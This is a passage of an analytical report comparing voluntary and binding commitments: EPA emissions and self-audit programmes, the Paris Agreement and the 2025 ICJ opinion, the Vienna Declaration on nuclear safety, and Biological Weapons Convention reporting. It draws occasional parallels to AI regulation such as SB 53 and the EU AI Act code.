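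Much of that reduction would have happened without the programme. The baseline was 1988, so the total included cuts that companies made before the EPA invited anyone to join. It also included cuts by companies that never joined. Two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, damage the ozone layer, and in 1990 Congress ordered an end to their production, so a binding rule helped to meet the voluntary target. The general trend also helped, as the chemical industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996.

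Self-selection is a further problem. The EPA invited the largest emitters first, and large emitters tend to improve anyway, as King and Lenox noticed in their own data. A plant that has an accidental release one year and none the next appears to have improved. Heavy polluters also usually have cheap improvements left to make. A programme that recruits them will therefore record reductions even if it has no effect.

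Economists disagree about whether the programme itself had any effect. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that it led to significant reductions. According to Innes and Sam (2008), Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna argued in 2007 that this effect disappears once the analysis allows for changes that affected every company in a given year. Vidovic, Neha Khanna and Delgado (2013) listed two studies, which share an author, that found voluntary programmes of this kind quite effective, three that found them ineffective at best, and two, both on Responsible Care, that found them counter-productive.

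The EPA's reported halving is therefore a poor measure of what the promise achieved, which may have been close to nothing. Even so, the precise target made the claim testable, which a promise of "ongoing reduction" would not have done.

### Lighter penalties for companies that report themselves

In the early 1990s several states began to let companies keep their internal environmental audits secret from courts, and others proposed immunity for companies that reported and corrected their own violations. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, the EPA responded in 1995 with a more limited offer, its Audit Policy, which it revised in 2000. The policy guides officials' discretion over penalties, so in this case a voluntary commitment gains its legal effect through the regulator's leniency.

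An EPA penalty has one part that removes whatever the company gained by breaking the law and another that punishes the seriousness of the violation. A company that discovers a violation through systematic auditing and reports it can avoid all of the second part. If it discovered the violation in some other way but meets the remaining conditions, the second part is reduced by 75%. In either case, the company must report the violation within 21 days, usually correct it within 60, and act to prevent it from happening again. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

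Suppose a plant saved $40,000 by putting off a required filter, and the seriousness of the violation would add $100,000 to the penalty. The plant pays $140,000 if an inspector finds the violation, $40,000 if it reports itself after a systematic audit, and nothing if it stays silent and nobody finds out. Leaving aside the cost of the filter and any ethical motive, reporting saves money on average only when the chance of discovery exceeds 40/140, or about 29%, so the appeal of leniency depends on inspections.

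According to *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Many of these violations were small. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that more than 90% concerned reporting and record-keeping, and speculated that some companies might disclose minor lapses to distract regulators from larger ones.

Toffel and Short tested this suspicion by examining whether facilities that reported their own violations behaved better afterwards. They argued that most voluntary programmes reveal little about their members because joining requires too little of them. One EPA waste programme, for instance, let companies decide how much time and money to invest. Reporting a violation is riskier because it attracts attention, which a company with a lot to hide should want to avoid.

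In the 2008 version of the study, facilities that reported themselves later had fewer abnormal events, such as tank ruptures and spills, that released toxic chemicals. Regulators also inspected them less often, though the EPA had never promised this. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of either among those with poor records. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that self-reporters improved both their compliance and environmental performance, so they had earned the lighter treatment.

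Self-selection is less of a problem for this conclusion than for the studies of Responsible Care. Even if the companies that report themselves were already conscientious, a regulator can still use their reports to identify plants it can safely visit less often. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself, but another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others.

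Too much inspection relief could also undermine the policy. In the filter example, a plant that expects fewer inspections has less reason to report the next violation. The EPA's official position is that self-auditing doesn't replace inspection. The European Commission will also have to decide how much to relax oversight of signatories to its AI code, from whom it already expects to need less information.

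### When companies keep such promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which facilities subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to police themselves from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

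This last result is surprising given the first, because close inspection is also a kind of threat. To explain it, Short and Toffel argue that a company is more likely to regard a commitment as its own if it makes it freely, and that a threat can damage this motive while routine inspection of everyone does not.

Self-selection could produce the same pattern without any change in motives. Suppose 10 of 100 plants commit to policing themselves without prompting, and 8 follow through. The regulator then threatens the other 90, of which 50 commit and 22 follow through. The rate is 80% among the volunteers and 44% among the threatened plants because the threat persuaded reluctant companies to sign, not because it weakened anyone's resolve. The number of plants policing themselves has still risen from 8 to 30. Regulators may also threaten the plants they already suspect, which would widen the gap.

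A regulator could separate the two explanations by sending a threatening letter to a randomly chosen half of its plants and comparing the two halves, including plants that never made a commitment. Without such an experiment, the finding is a good reason to trust a commitment less when a company made it under threat, but a weak reason for regulators to stop making threats. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that regulators in Japan and Europe use the threat of stricter rules to encourage companies to join voluntary programmes. The American emissions data behind the model in which firms clean up to forestall a law suggest that such threats reduce pollution.

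The finding also concerns threats that push companies into making a promise, not penalties for breaking one. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions imposed by informed outsiders, and the nuclear institute is their best example. Short and Toffel's evidence does not contradict this, and they say that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

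The two kinds of threat appear in separate AI laws. SB 53 punishes broken promises, while the threat of common rules under the AI Act pushed developers towards agreeing on a code. If Short and Toffel are right, some companies signed that code intending to do little more than they had to, and the AI Office would learn more from inspecting signatories than from knowing who signed.

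## The Paris Agreement's binding procedures and self-chosen targets

The American factories made their promises alongside existing binding laws, while the Paris Agreement combines a binding rule and a voluntary commitment in one text. Under this climate treaty, which governments adopted in December 2015, each member state must set a target for its greenhouse gas emissions, but it chooses the target itself and doesn't break the treaty by missing it. Together the targets are supposed to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and if possible to 1.5°C.

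### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* requires each state to prepare, submit and maintain successive targets "that it intends to achieve", called nationally determined contributions. Each state must submit a new target every five years, give other states the information they need to understand it, and take domestic measures aimed at meeting it.

The verbs show which clauses bind.

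| Provision | What it asks of a state | Verb | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4(2), first sentence | Prepare, submit and maintain targets | "shall" | Binding |
| Article 4(9) | Submit a target every five years | "shall" | Binding |
| Article 4(2), second sentence | Take measures at home aimed at the target | "shall" | Binding, but only as a duty to try |
| Article 4(3) | Go beyond the last target and show the "highest possible ambition" | "will" | Disputed until 2025 |
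| Article 4(4) | Lead with cuts across the whole economy, if a developed country | "should" | Not binding |

On the last day in Paris, the draft of Article 4(4) still used "shall." The American delegation objected, and the secretariat changed the word to "should" as a technical correction. A binding duty to cut emissions might have required the consent of the US Senate, which President Obama had little hope of getting.

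Some lawyers doubted that the Paris Agreement was a treaty. Anne-Marie Slaughter and Richard Falk pointed out that domestic courts can't necessarily apply it and that it has no enforcement mechanism. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, accepted both points but replied that neither determines whether an agreement is a treaty. A treaty can contain clauses that create no legal obligation, and the Paris Agreement mixes mandatory and non-mandatory provisions throughout. Rajamani, in *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, sorted the main clauses along a spectrum from hard obligations to "non-obligations" and found the boundaries blurred.

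Article 13 of the Paris Agreement requires states to report their emissions and their progress toward their targets. Experts check the reports but may not judge whether a state's target is adequate. Each state then takes part in a session where other governments can question it. Under Article 14, the states assess their collective progress every five years, and the findings are supposed to inform the next round of targets.

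Article 15 adds a compliance committee, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Under rules the states adopted in 2018, it can open a case on its own initiative if a state has not submitted a target or a compulsory report, but it may not address what the target contains. So it could not open a case over an almost worthless target that was submitted on time. It can advise the state, help it look for finance, recommend a plan and publish findings of fact. California's SB 53 also requires developers to write a document whose content they choose, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't follow it.

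### Kyoto and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 made the emissions targets themselves binding. It set targets for 37 developed and formerly communist states and for the EU, which together had to cut emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

The Kyoto Protocol formally penalized a state that exceeded its target by deducting 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period for every excess tonne. The penalty could only affect a state that accepted a target for that next period, and any state could leave on a year's notice. Canada had promised a 6% cut from its 1990 level, but its emissions were well above that level. It gave notice in December 2011 and had left by mid-December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended. The psychologist Mark Hurlstone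 described the protocol in a lecture as legally binding but easy to opt out of. The second period, from 2013 to 2020, went worse because the amendment that created it entered into force only on the period's last day.

This history is the main evidence that legal force reduces participation. In Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate*, the political scientist David Victor makes the general argument that if targets bind, diplomats may weaken them until their countries can comfortably comply, or governments may refuse to sign or later withdraw. Non-binding targets let a government promise something it isn't sure it can deliver. Bodansky's *The Paris Climate Change Agreement* (2016) similarly calls the modest approach of Paris a firmer foundation than Kyoto's.

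In *Legally binding versus non-legally binding instruments*, Bodansky explains that binding terms signal a stronger commitment, especially where a legislature has to approve them, and can have effects in domestic law. But he concludes that nobody can say definitively how much legal force matters, since openness and precise wording also make a difference.

### The advisory opinion of July 2025

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change, and the court answered on 23 July 2025. United Nations University's *Delivering Climate Justice?* notes that the court's advisory opinions aren't binding but strongly influence how governments and other courts interpret the law. Much of the argument was about whether states are free to set whatever targets they like. Several governments told the court that the content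 of their targets was "self-defined" or at their discretion.

The court disagreed in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). It first considered the treaty's temperature goal. Article 2 lists "well below 2°C" first and 1.5°C second, but at conferences in 2021 and 2023 the parties had resolved to pursue 1.5°C. The court treated those decisions as agreements on how to interpret the treaty, so it took 1.5°C as the primary goal. A conference decision that creates no duty of its own can thus make an existing duty more demanding.

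Next it turned to the targets. Article 4(2) doesn't mention their content, but Article 4(3) says that each new target "will" go beyond the last and reflect the state's highest possible ambition. Some governments read "will" as mere encouragement. The court read it as prescriptive, partly because the treaty's rules on transparency and accounting would be meaningless if states had unlimited discretion. Three things follow for a state setting a target:

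- The target must be more demanding than the one before.
- The state must do its utmost, by a "stringent" standard of care that varies with its wealth, its circumstances and its past emissions.
- All the targets taken together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

The court also said that a state doesn't have to guarantee that it will meet its target, but must make its best efforts, using measures reasonably capable of achieving it, such as laws and a working system to enforce them. This duty also covers the emissions of private companies. A government is in breach if it announces a target and then does nothing, but not if it tries seriously and falls short.

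The third requirement for targets is hard to apply to any single state. If three countries with equal emissions needed to cut their total by 45% but pledged cuts of 10%, 15% and 20%, their total would fall by only 15%. The court gave no formula for dividing the remaining 30 percentage points, and each government can say that its pledge was the most its economy could bear. A target weaker than the state's previous one would be much easier to judge. So would a target without any explanation, because the 2018 rules require each state to explain why it considers its target fair and ambitious.

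The opinion gives litigants more scope to challenge a target than the compliance committee has, because a court can examine the target's content. It may also lead cautious governments to pledge less, because a state must now make a serious effort towards whatever it announces. The rule that targets must rise only partly limits this incentive, since the increase can be very small.

### A laboratory test of pledge and review

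The Paris Agreement relies on the idea that states will promise more and do more when others can judge them. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this with 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played a game for real money in groups of five.

Each player had 5 black poker chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red ones worth €1 each. Each chip given to the common pool paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, out of a possible 100, a "catastrophe" cost every player €20. Above 50, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. Giving a red chip at that stage therefore cost a player €1 and was worth only €0.45 to her (the €0.05, plus 2% of €20), but it was worth €2.25 to the five players together. Each player went home with €24 if everybody gave everything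 and €14.50 if nobody gave anything.

The players first chose a group target, then announced individual pledges, and then gave chips in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. One version of the game had no review. In the other three, players graded one another on the German school scale after the pledges, between the two rounds of giving, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

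Review raised players' promises much more than their contributions. Players who expected grading after the pledges or at the end proposed group targets of about 92 chips, against 79 without any review, and pledges rose somewhat as well. Grading after the pledges or between the rounds made no significant difference to contributions. Contributions were 19% higher with grading at the end, which cut the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, but with only ten groups in each of the two versions being compared, a gap of that size could have been luck. In all four versions, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge.

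Players who graded early, when they could judge only by the pledges, gave better grades for high pledges. Those who graded at the end marked high pledgers down because many hadn't contributed what they promised. Players who pledged little nearly always contributed little, but contributions from high pledgers varied between high and low.

First-round giving was the main difference between the best groups and the worst. In the 11 groups that gave at least 75 chips, almost nobody gave five or fewer in that round. The six groups that gave 50 or fewer had on average between one and two players who did, and the other players then gave less in response.

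Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real pledges come in units that are hard to compare and that larger groups usually cooperate less, so Paris should work worse than a game with five students. Repetition could help, since the students played for money only once, whereas states will meet again in five years with their records in view. But it may not be enough. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, found that pledge and review failed to improve cooperation in their experiment, although it could act as a safeguard. Pledge and review has raised contributions in some other laboratory games, so the design matters, but Barrett and Dannenberg's distinction between promising more and doing more is the one to check against the actual targets.

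### Which pledges experts believe

A pledge can also be useful because other governments and investors believe it. According to UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?*, Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg (2022) asked more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences to rate countries' pledges, including their own country's. They rated how ambitious each pledge was, given the country's economic strength, and how likely the country was to keep it.

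The most ambitious pledges were also the most credible, and Europe ranked first on both measures. China, Australia, South Africa and India followed, and the United States and Brazil ranked last for credibility. In the statistical analysis, countries with stable and capable government institutions tended to make more credible pledges, while dependence on fossil fuels and exposure to climate damage explained little of the difference in credibility.

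Victor concluded that the results don't support the common fear that governments will announce bold non-binding targets they don't intend to meet. The results are reasonable evidence, but they measure experts' beliefs rather than governments' conduct. An expert who admires a government may, because of that admiration, rate both its ambition and its honesty highly. Ambition relative to economic strength is also a less demanding standard than the one the court later adopted, so a pledge could score well and still be far too small to limit warming to 1.5°C.

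Lumkowsky told Inside Climate News, in *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, that the experts had finished answering in 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, which partly explains the poor American rating. In a commentary that Tsinghua University reproduced, F. Teng argued that the trust in poorer countries' pledges may depend on money that hasn't arrived, because the experts may have assumed that rich countries would pay for much of the work.

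Another possible explanation for Europe's lead is that the EU's target is binding under its own law. The Paris Agreement lets parties choose their own targets, but since 2021 EU law has required a cut in net emissions of at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030.

### Targets and emissions

The binding part of the treaty also has compliance problems. The third round of targets, for 2035, was due in February 2025. UN News (2025) reported that only 60 states, under a third, had submitted one by the end of that September. A year later about two-thirds of countries had done so, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The court described submitting a target as a duty of result, meaning that trying is not enough, but many states were well over a year late and faced no penalty.

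UNEP compares the targets with what the temperature goal requires. It now thinks the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C, so its benchmark is a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

| Cut in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If states meet their targets in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed for the path back to 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

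For 2035, the states have promised between a quarter and a third of the necessary cut. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reported that warming would reach about 2.6°C by 2100 if they kept those promises and 2.8°C under current policies. Even perfect compliance with the present targets would therefore reduce warming by only about 0.2°C, much less than better targets would.

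The latest round of targets hardly lowered projected warming, which is still 2.6°C under the 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier, according to Climate Action Tracker's independent estimate, *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Most governments had probably done much of the work on their new targets before the court gave its opinion, so this is weak evidence of the opinion's effect. The next round will be a fairer test. At their conference in Antalya in November 2026, states failed to reach consensus on what a target should contain, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). The item moves to next year's agenda.

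Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported that emissions growth slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, and that the 2025 total of 58.4 billion tonnes was about the same as in 2024. UNEP also reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. Solar power has grown seven times faster than forecasters expected when states adopted the treaty, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). How much of this the treaty caused is unknown, because solar panels would have become cheaper anyway and nobody can observe the same decade without Paris.

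### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. A state may give notice of withdrawal once the treaty has been in force for it for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. The first US withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and the country rejoined under President Biden in February 2021, so its treaty duties lapsed for less than four months. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

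The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement ended its duty to submit targets, report under the treaty and pursue measures towards its existing target. UNEP removed the American pledge from its global totals and used projections from current policies instead. This made the gap between states' pledges and their actions look narrower, although no state had done more. UNEP had estimated in 2025 that the withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming.

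The withdrawal probably didn't cause the rise in American emissions. They rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than in any other country, because of higher electricity demand and a recovery in coal power, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The United States was still a party to the agreement throughout that year. Its target hadn't restrained the policies that followed Trump's return to office, including withdrawal from the treaty.

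Leaving did not end all of the United States' legal duties either. The court held that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, also obliges them to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate. A state outside the climate treaties has to show that its own policies meet those duties. Like Meta under the EU's AI Act, it is still bound by the underlying rule but lacks the usual way of showing compliance. But no regulator can request information from the United States, as one can from Meta.

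### Would binding targets have done better?

Critics of the Paris design can point to the table above. After ten years in which states chose their own targets, those targets cover at most a third of the necessary cut, and neither review nor concern for reputation has closed the gap. If states had to meet their targets, their promises would at least be firm.

Making the targets binding would not by itself have made them more ambitious, and the American record suggests that fewer countries would have accepted them. The United States never joined Kyoto but has joined Paris twice. Canada left Kyoto over a binding target and has remained in Paris. The two American withdrawals from Paris weaken the case for self-chosen targets, which were supposed to keep reluctant states in the agreement, but a country that joins a treaty and later leaves still contributes more to it than one that never joins.

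Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that pledge and review harms cooperation, so they would keep it and add narrower agreements that bind states on one gas or one industry, where governments can reward countries that join and penalize those that stay out. Their main example in June 2016 was a proposal to limit hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, through the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Four months later, governments agreed to binding limits on those gases in Kigali, Rwanda.

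## Political promises added to the nuclear safety and biological weapons treaties

Members of the nuclear safety and biological weapons treaties later wanted more than the treaties required but could not agree on stronger law, so they made politically binding promises to one another. In the Paris Agreement, by contrast, governments wrote the binding duties and the self-chosen targets at the same time.

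### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994 in response to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. By 2015 its 77 members included every country with nuclear power plants except Iran, according to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015). Members must maintain a high level of safety and an independent regulator, but the convention sets no technical benchmarks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes detailed safety standards, which are voluntary.

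Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety must report on how they carry out their duties under it. About every three years they question one another's reports at a review meeting, which is mostly closed to the public and can't penalize anyone. In 2010 Japan reported that it had "ensured implementation" of the convention. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, it appeared to Hibbs that Japan had not upheld the provisions on independent regulation and safe siting.

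Russia and Switzerland then proposed making the IAEA's standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower change, a new paragraph in Article 18, which covers the design and construction of plants. A two-thirds majority at the 2014 review meeting voted to hold a conference on the proposal. The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and adopted the Vienna Declaration instead. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains both texts.

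| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| New plants | "shall be designed and constructed" to prevent accidents and, if one occurs, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off site | "are to be designed, sited, and constructed" to prevent accidents, mitigate such releases, and avoid early releases or ones large enough to require long-term protective measures |
| Existing plants | The same objectives "shall also be applied", to identify and carry out appropriate improvements | Regular safety assessments throughout the plant's life, and timely improvements where "reasonably practicable or achievable" |
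| IAEA standards | No provision | National rules are to take them into account |
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratified it | Principles to guide states "as appropriate" |
| Start | After three-quarters of members had ratified | Immediately |

Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, thought the declaration was in part more specific than his own country's proposal, according to ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. It was more specific about early and large releases. But "avoiding" long-term contamination became "mitigating" it, and the words "as appropriate" let each state decide when the principles apply.

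The promise about existing plants also added less than it seems to. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* already required safety assessments throughout a plant's life, and its Article 6 required reasonably practicable improvements to plants that existed when a state joined. The promise mainly added a stated objective for those improvements.

Suppose a regulator examines a reactor from 1975 that could not contain a molten core. The Swiss text would have required the regulator to start from the goal of avoiding long-term contamination and ask which improvements would bring the plant closer to it. The government could still have argued about which improvements were "appropriate", but only as a question of what its legal duty required. Under the declaration, the government can decide that a refit isn't reasonably practicable, explain this in its next report, and still have kept its promise.

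### Why the large nuclear powers refused

Cost was the most concrete objection. Countries with older reactors, especially the United States, argued that they would have to shut down plants that were too expensive or technically impossible to refit. European governments had required upgrades for years, and Hibbs points out that plant owners there could afford them because electricity markets were highly regulated and monopolistic. American plants had to compete on price. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* cited industry estimates that French utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones.

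American officials also argued that the amendment would take many years to enter into force and that some members would never ratify it. A senior State Department official compared the amendment to putting "a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen" (Dahl, *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*). Russia and Canada opposed it too. Some diplomats feared that a stricter convention would put off countries that were reluctant to submit to peer review (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*).

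The worry about delay had a precedent in another treaty, on the physical protection of nuclear material, whose members adopted an amendment in 2005 that did not enter into force until 2016. But the argument was partly circular, because the governments warning that national parliaments would block the Swiss amendment were among those whose own parliaments were likely to block it. Wanner called the resistance largely political and said that many countries could not have ratified the amendment for domestic reasons.

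Companies also had an interest in the outcome because their reactor designs handle a molten core differently. The American AP1000 keeps it inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR catches it in a structure outside. Hibbs reports that manufacturers urged their governments to make sure no new requirement would count against their own design.

### Reporting on the declaration

The declaration required members to apply its principles in their national reports from the next review meeting, in 2017. According to Jammal (2017), in *Report of the President of the Review Meeting*, a majority said at that meeting that their rules already reflected the principles or would do so once they started a nuclear programme. A few reported technical problems or a lack of guidance in applying the principles to existing reactors, the issue that had defeated the amendment.

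Germany proposed writing the declaration into the official guidance for national reports. Members disagreed about how far future meetings should discuss the principles and needed three breakout sessions to reach consensus. They settled on a sentence saying the principles should continue to guide their actions and especially their reports.

The pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting. By the next one, all but one of the members that operated nuclear plants had addressed the principles in their reports, and the remaining member covered them in its presentation, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2023). In April 2026, members gave the subject one short paragraph, noting that their reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the principles.

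At that same meeting, 13 of the 98 members had sent no report, although the convention requires one, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). None of the 13 operates a nuclear power plant, so the missing reports matter little for safety. But countries with reactors have a better record of keeping a political promise to report than some countries without reactors have of keeping a legal duty to report. In this case, having something to report and a regulator with the staff to write it seems to matter more than legal force.

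Good reporting does not show that plants are safer, because each state describes its own use of principles that it need only apply "as appropriate", and the discussion takes place in closed sessions. The IAEA's commission on safety standards also found that the declaration's technical elements were already in the agency's own requirements, so states that followed those requirements had little to change. It would be much better evidence if a regulator outside Europe ordered a costly upgrade and cited the declaration as its reason.

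### The EU's binding version

The EU had made a similar aim binding on its members seven months before the Vienna conference. Its directive of 8 July 2014 (2014/87/Euratom) requires national law to set the objective of preventing accidents and avoiding early or large radioactive releases. The objective applies in full to plants that first receive a construction licence after 14 August 2014. For older plants, it is a reference point for timely improvements that are "reasonably practicable". Member states had until August 2017 to put the directive into national law, and the European Commission can take any state that fails to do so to the EU's Court of Justice. Member states must also review one another's plants on a chosen technical topic at least every six years.

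The directive therefore contains nearly the same qualification for old plants as the declaration. This weakens the claim that binding rules would have closed America's older reactors, at least if Switzerland had proposed the EU's wording. The objections about sovereignty and ratification would still have applied.

The EU also had an easier task. Its governments could adopt the directive in the Council without asking each parliament to ratify it, and many of their regulators already required upgrades. The directive may have changed European practice less than its legal force suggests. Its main advantage over the declaration is that a government can't drop the objective without breaking EU law.

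### Was the declaration the most that Switzerland could get?

Switzerland might have won a vote on an amendment, since the convention allows a two-thirds majority to adopt one. Wanner expected support from countries without nuclear plants and from European states that already had such rules. But an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The new rule would not have covered reactors in the United States, China and India, and most of the countries it bound would have had no reactors or already had such rules. For old reactors in the large nuclear states, the declaration was very probably the most that Switzerland could get.

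The case is weaker for new reactors. According to Hibbs, many members did not object in principle to the amendment's effect on new plants. A binding rule for new plants alone might have been possible, and the declaration left less reason to try for one. By April 2026, 26 members were building or considering nuclear plants, and three of them were building their first. The procedure also helped the opponents. A working group agreed before the conference that it should proceed by consensus, so no government had to vote openly against stricter safety rules. France's regulator called the result a setback because it "does not strengthen the legal obligations" of members.

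Russia's representative told the conference that, for his country, one of the main outcomes was that the convention's "integrity" had been maintained (Berdennikov, 2015, *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov*). This confirms that Russia wanted no amendment, but not that it would have accepted one if the declaration had been unavailable.

The working group's drafts and the delegations' instructions could show whether the declaration displaced a binding law. If a delegation offered a binding text that covered only new plants, and the United States and Russia refused it, the declaration displaced nothing. If an opposing country's officials privately found such a text acceptable but preferred the declaration because it would end the debate, then the declaration did displace a law.

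### Annual reports on biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. Its 189 members may not develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The treaty has no inspectors and, unlike the chemical weapons treaty, no international organization to carry it out. It has only a support unit, which members expanded from three staff to four in 2022.

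In 1986 members agreed to exchange information every year to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", in the words of a United Nations document on the exchanges. They expanded the subjects from four to eight in 1991 and reduced them to six in 2011. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), each state should report by 15 April on:

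- research centres, laboratories and biological defence programmes
- outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins
- its efforts to publish research results and promote their use
- laws and regulations
- past offensive and defensive programmes
- vaccine production facilities

The reports are useful because much of the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons. Suppose a country builds a high-security laboratory near its border. Its neighbour can check the report's innocent explanation of the work against what it can see, or ask why the laboratory is missing if the report omits it.

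The record is 113 reports in one year, from 60% of members. By 12 September 2025, 108 had arrived that year, and the support unit expected a new record. Most states that skip a year report in other years. In the Middle East, for example, 17 of 19 members have reported at least once, but only 13 did so in at least three of the previous five years.

A missing report is poor evidence of a weapons programme, since many governments have little to declare and few officials to fill in the forms. A completed report does not reliably rule one out either. The Soviet Union began submitting reports in 1987 while running an enormous secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Shearer, Potter and colleagues list further weaknesses in *BWC confidence building measures*: doubts about accuracy, little analysis of what states send in, and restricted access to many of the reports. Publishing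 and comparing the existing reports would do more to expose a false declaration than raising their number from 113 to 189, which would solve none of these problems.

### The protocol that failed

Members did try to make verification binding. In 1991, the conference that expanded the annual reports also appointed experts to study how to verify the treaty. A group of member states began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by 2001 the group's chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, states would have declared relevant facilities, an international organization would have visited some of them, and members could have requested investigations of suspected violations.

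The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. It argued that the inspections wouldn't catch a determined cheat but could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The other members did not continue negotiating without it. On the last day of the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The conference's president said the final declaration was about 95% finished by then, but members adjourned for eleven months, as Pearson and Sims (2002) describe in *The Resumed Fifth BTWC Review Conference*. When they returned in November 2002, they agreed on a programme of annual meetings instead of a protocol.

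### The current talks

Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, including "possible legally binding measures". The group covers seven topics, including verification and the annual reports, and adopts its report by consensus. Members will decide what to do with the recommendations at their next review conference, in 2027.

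Frederico Meyer, the group's Brazilian chairman, began its ninth session in August 2026 by warning that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegations then reopened passages they had accepted in informal talks. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Russia wanted members to consider its proposal that the annual reports cover military laboratories abroad. Iran and Russia had been the main objectors in earlier sessions.

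On the second day, Meyer announced that delegations had agreed on 90.6% of the text. This figure is less reassuring than it seems, because states can withdraw their agreement to every passage if they don't agree on the whole, and the 2001 conference had reached 95%. Meyer set aside some of the hardest subjects, including economic sanctions and whether the new bodies should work by consensus. The best-developed parts of the draft would create an advisory body on science and a mechanism for international cooperation, neither of which would send inspectors to laboratories.

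The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Meyer wanted the 2027 conference to be able to put decisions into effect at once, because states might otherwise have to wait for the next one in 2032.

### Did the reports take the pressure off?

The timing of the 1991 decisions is good evidence that the annual reports did not displace a binding protocol. Members expanded the reports and began work on verification at the same conference, then negotiated a protocol for six years while the reports continued. The American objections of 2001 concerned inspections themselves, so they would have applied just as strongly without the reports.

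The second reading is more plausible for the period after 2001. Governments that opposed a protocol could support better forms, electronic submission and more meetings, and so appear cooperative while giving up little. Because decisions require consensus, modest improvements are also much easier to agree on than a verification system, so diplomats may spend their limited time on what they can finish. But two decades of reports did not end the demand for binding measures, which the 2022 mandate expressly includes.

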